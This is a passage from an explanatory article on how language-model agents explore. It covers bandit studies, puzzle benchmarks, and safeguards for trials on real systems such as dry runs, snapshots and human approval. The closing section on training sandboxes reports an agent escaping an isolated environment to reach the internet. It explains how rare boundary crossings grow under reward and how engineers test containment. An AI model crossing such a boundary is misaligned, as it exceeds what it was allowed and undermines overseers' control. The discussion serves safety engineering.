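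Only one combination of model and prompt explored reliably. GPT-4 earned about as much as Thompson sampling when the prompt hinted at exploring, listed each button's average reward so far, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Without the averages, it again failed to explore reliably. An engineer can easily calculate averages for five buttons, but a long software project has no such simple summary.

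Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the cause in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Given ten buttons and 50 rounds, the two larger models tried 65 percent of the buttons and the smallest tried 40 percent when they reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning, all three tried only 25 percent. The models stopped trying new buttons and kept choosing the best one they had found so far.

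Schmied and colleagues asked the largest model to calculate the upper confidence bounds and then act on them. It identified the correct button 87 percent of the time, but pressed that button in only 21 percent of those cases. In 58 percent of them, it pressed the button with the highest bound among those it had already tried.

Simple remedies helped. When a program tried every button once at the start, the largest model did almost as well as the UCB algorithm. Fine-tuning the smallest model on the game with reinforcement learning raised the share of buttons it tried by 12 percentage points. Adding a reward of 1 for each new button it tried raised that share from 50 to 70 percent. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) extends this to text-based household, science and crafting tasks. Agents trained specifically to explore did substantially better at the tasks that followed.

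### What the models of 2026 do

Some newer models still settle on one option too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5, GPT-4 and a small open model delegated arithmetic questions to one of two assistants, which were right 60 and 50 percent of the time, the same odds as the two slot machines. Over 30 runs of 50 rounds, the models mostly chose one assistant within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and it was frequently the worse one. In larger tests, telling the models to balance exploration and exploitation often worked less well than picking assistants at random. Letting an algorithm based on upper confidence bounds choose the assistant worked much better.

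The two-assistant test is hard to pass. Even an agent that tried each assistant 25 times would rank them wrongly about a quarter of the time, and always choosing the worse one loses only five questions on average. But an agent that never reconsiders keeps losing questions at the same rate in a longer task.

*Explore or Confirm?* (2026) separates two ways of doing badly when measurements are noisy. An agent may never measure the best option, or it may measure a good one and then pick another. For four of the models tested, the average losses were:

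| Model | Lost by not measuring anything better | Lost by picking wrongly among measured options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.38 |

Every model lost more performance by exploring too little than by choosing badly among the options it found. Gemini 3.1 Pro found better options than the other models but was worse at picking out the best ones, so its final choices were about as good as theirs. The models ran with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting, so these results probably understate how well they can perform.

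More reasoning does not reliably improve exploration, however. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92 percent of their written reasoning, but how strongly they expressed the intention to explore did not correlate with how new or rare their next trial was. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that agents in small grid worlds often had relevant information that their actions did not reflect. Prior knowledge can also mislead a model. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that the options' names bias a model's exploration.

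On other tasks, the best models now explore very well. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) had models choose experiments to work out the mechanism of a chemical reaction. After five rounds, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the mechanism more often than either of two baselines, Bayesian optimisation and a design that spreads experiments evenly. GPT-5.4 only matched the even design, the stronger baseline, and a smaller open model did worse than both baselines.

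Progress has been fastest on *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of puzzle games without instructions. An agent must learn by acting what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all the games. The blogger ddxgz noted in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap between frontier models* that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18 percent in spring 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent in one that kept its reasoning between steps. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 at 98 percent.

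Part of this progress came from memory. An agent can choose its next trial better when it remembers why it made earlier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent when the test software discarded its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the tripling to keeping that reasoning and summarising older steps.

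The leading language models of late 2026 can explore an unfamiliar puzzle more efficiently than most people, so poor exploration is not a fixed defect of language models, although several smaller models released that autumn still score below 6 percent. It is less clear how well language models explore when results are noisy. A move in a puzzle usually has a visible effect, whereas one payout from a slot machine is weak evidence, and the tests with noise used older models or little reasoning. When results are noisy and the options are few, an engineer can still use UCB or Thompson sampling to choose between them.

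### Trials on a working system

Mistakes in these tests lose points or use up moves or simulated experiments. On a company's computers, an agent's trials can change files, send messages and spend money. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) counts an action by a software agent as exploratory if it is a reasonable probe that tells the agent something useful. A failed command qualifies if it reveals a missing tool and the agent adapts, but repeating the same failure does not. This describes a well-targeted trial well, but it leaves out safety. Deleting a folder to find out which programs need it could be very informative, but it could also break those programs.

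Some ways of making trials safer work in software but not for a robot on a staircase. Suppose an agent has to move a database in ten steps, choosing at each step between two commands, one of which is wrong. Most wrong commands just stop the attempt, but the one at step 7 erases the customer records.

The agent can test actions first, either on a copy of the system or in a model it has learned. GPT-6 Astra did something similar in the puzzle games, where it used a compact notation to write down the rules it had discovered and then planned with them. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent that directs its trials towards whatever its learned model covers worst. Without that guidance, the agent tended to keep rearranging familiar objects and missed the interaction it needed.

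Rehearsing plans in a learned model can make an agent much safer. In the experiments on risk-triggered search, a robot arm reached its target safely far more often when a program checked its plans this way, though the arm still often broke a limit. Errors in a learned model also add up over a long plan. A model that predicts each step correctly 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, gets all the steps of a ten-step plan right only about 60 percent of the time.

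In a dry run, the real program lists the changes it would make without making them. At step 7 the list would include the customer records, so the agent or a supervisor could stop there. This avoids the errors of a learned model, but only if the tool supports dry runs and reports every effect. The system can also change between the dry run and the real run.

A snapshot is a saved copy of the system's state that an engineer can restore later. Much of the theory assumes that an agent can always return to an earlier state, and snapshots make this possible. If the engineer restores the database after every failed attempt and the agent remembers which commands were wrong, it finishes by its eleventh attempt, like the robot in a building without a stairwell. The agent must not be able to delete the snapshots, and restoring one also erases any work that other people have done since it was saved.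 Restoring a snapshot can't undo effects outside the system, such as emails that a wrong command sent to every customer.

For such steps the agent can ask a person for approval, much as the robot asks its mentor at junction 7. Asking only about irreversible steps means fewer questions, but it requires recognising which steps are irreversible. Suppose a rule misses one irreversible command in twenty, and the person reviewing the rest wrongly approves one harmful command in twenty. About 10 percent of harmful irreversible commands then get through. A dry run helps here too, because the reviewer can see what a command would do instead of guessing from its name.

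### The boundary around training

Approving each step is impractical during training because an agent may make millions of attempts. Engineers instead use an isolated environment, often called a sandbox, where the agent can delete files or crash programs without affecting anything outside, and they reset it after each attempt. The isolation and resets make random trial acceptable, as it is in a video game.

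The whole argument depends on the sandbox's isolation. If an agent has a one in a million chance of crossing the boundary in each attempt, it will almost certainly cross at least once in ten million attempts. If crossing also helps the agent earn a reward, training will make it more common. A penalty on harm inside the sandbox does not help, because it does not count what happens outside.

*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent reached the internet from an isolated environment. A boundary around exploration is an assumption, like the slope limit in SafeOpt, and engineers have to test it before they rely on it. They can have people and other programs try to get past it and count how many attempts succeed. If 300 independent attempts all fail, they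 can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one such attempt in 100 would succeed, but that still allows thousands of successes in a million attempts. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of attempts tested. A more capable model may try others, so engineers need to repeat the test with each new model and keep a way to stop the training from outside.
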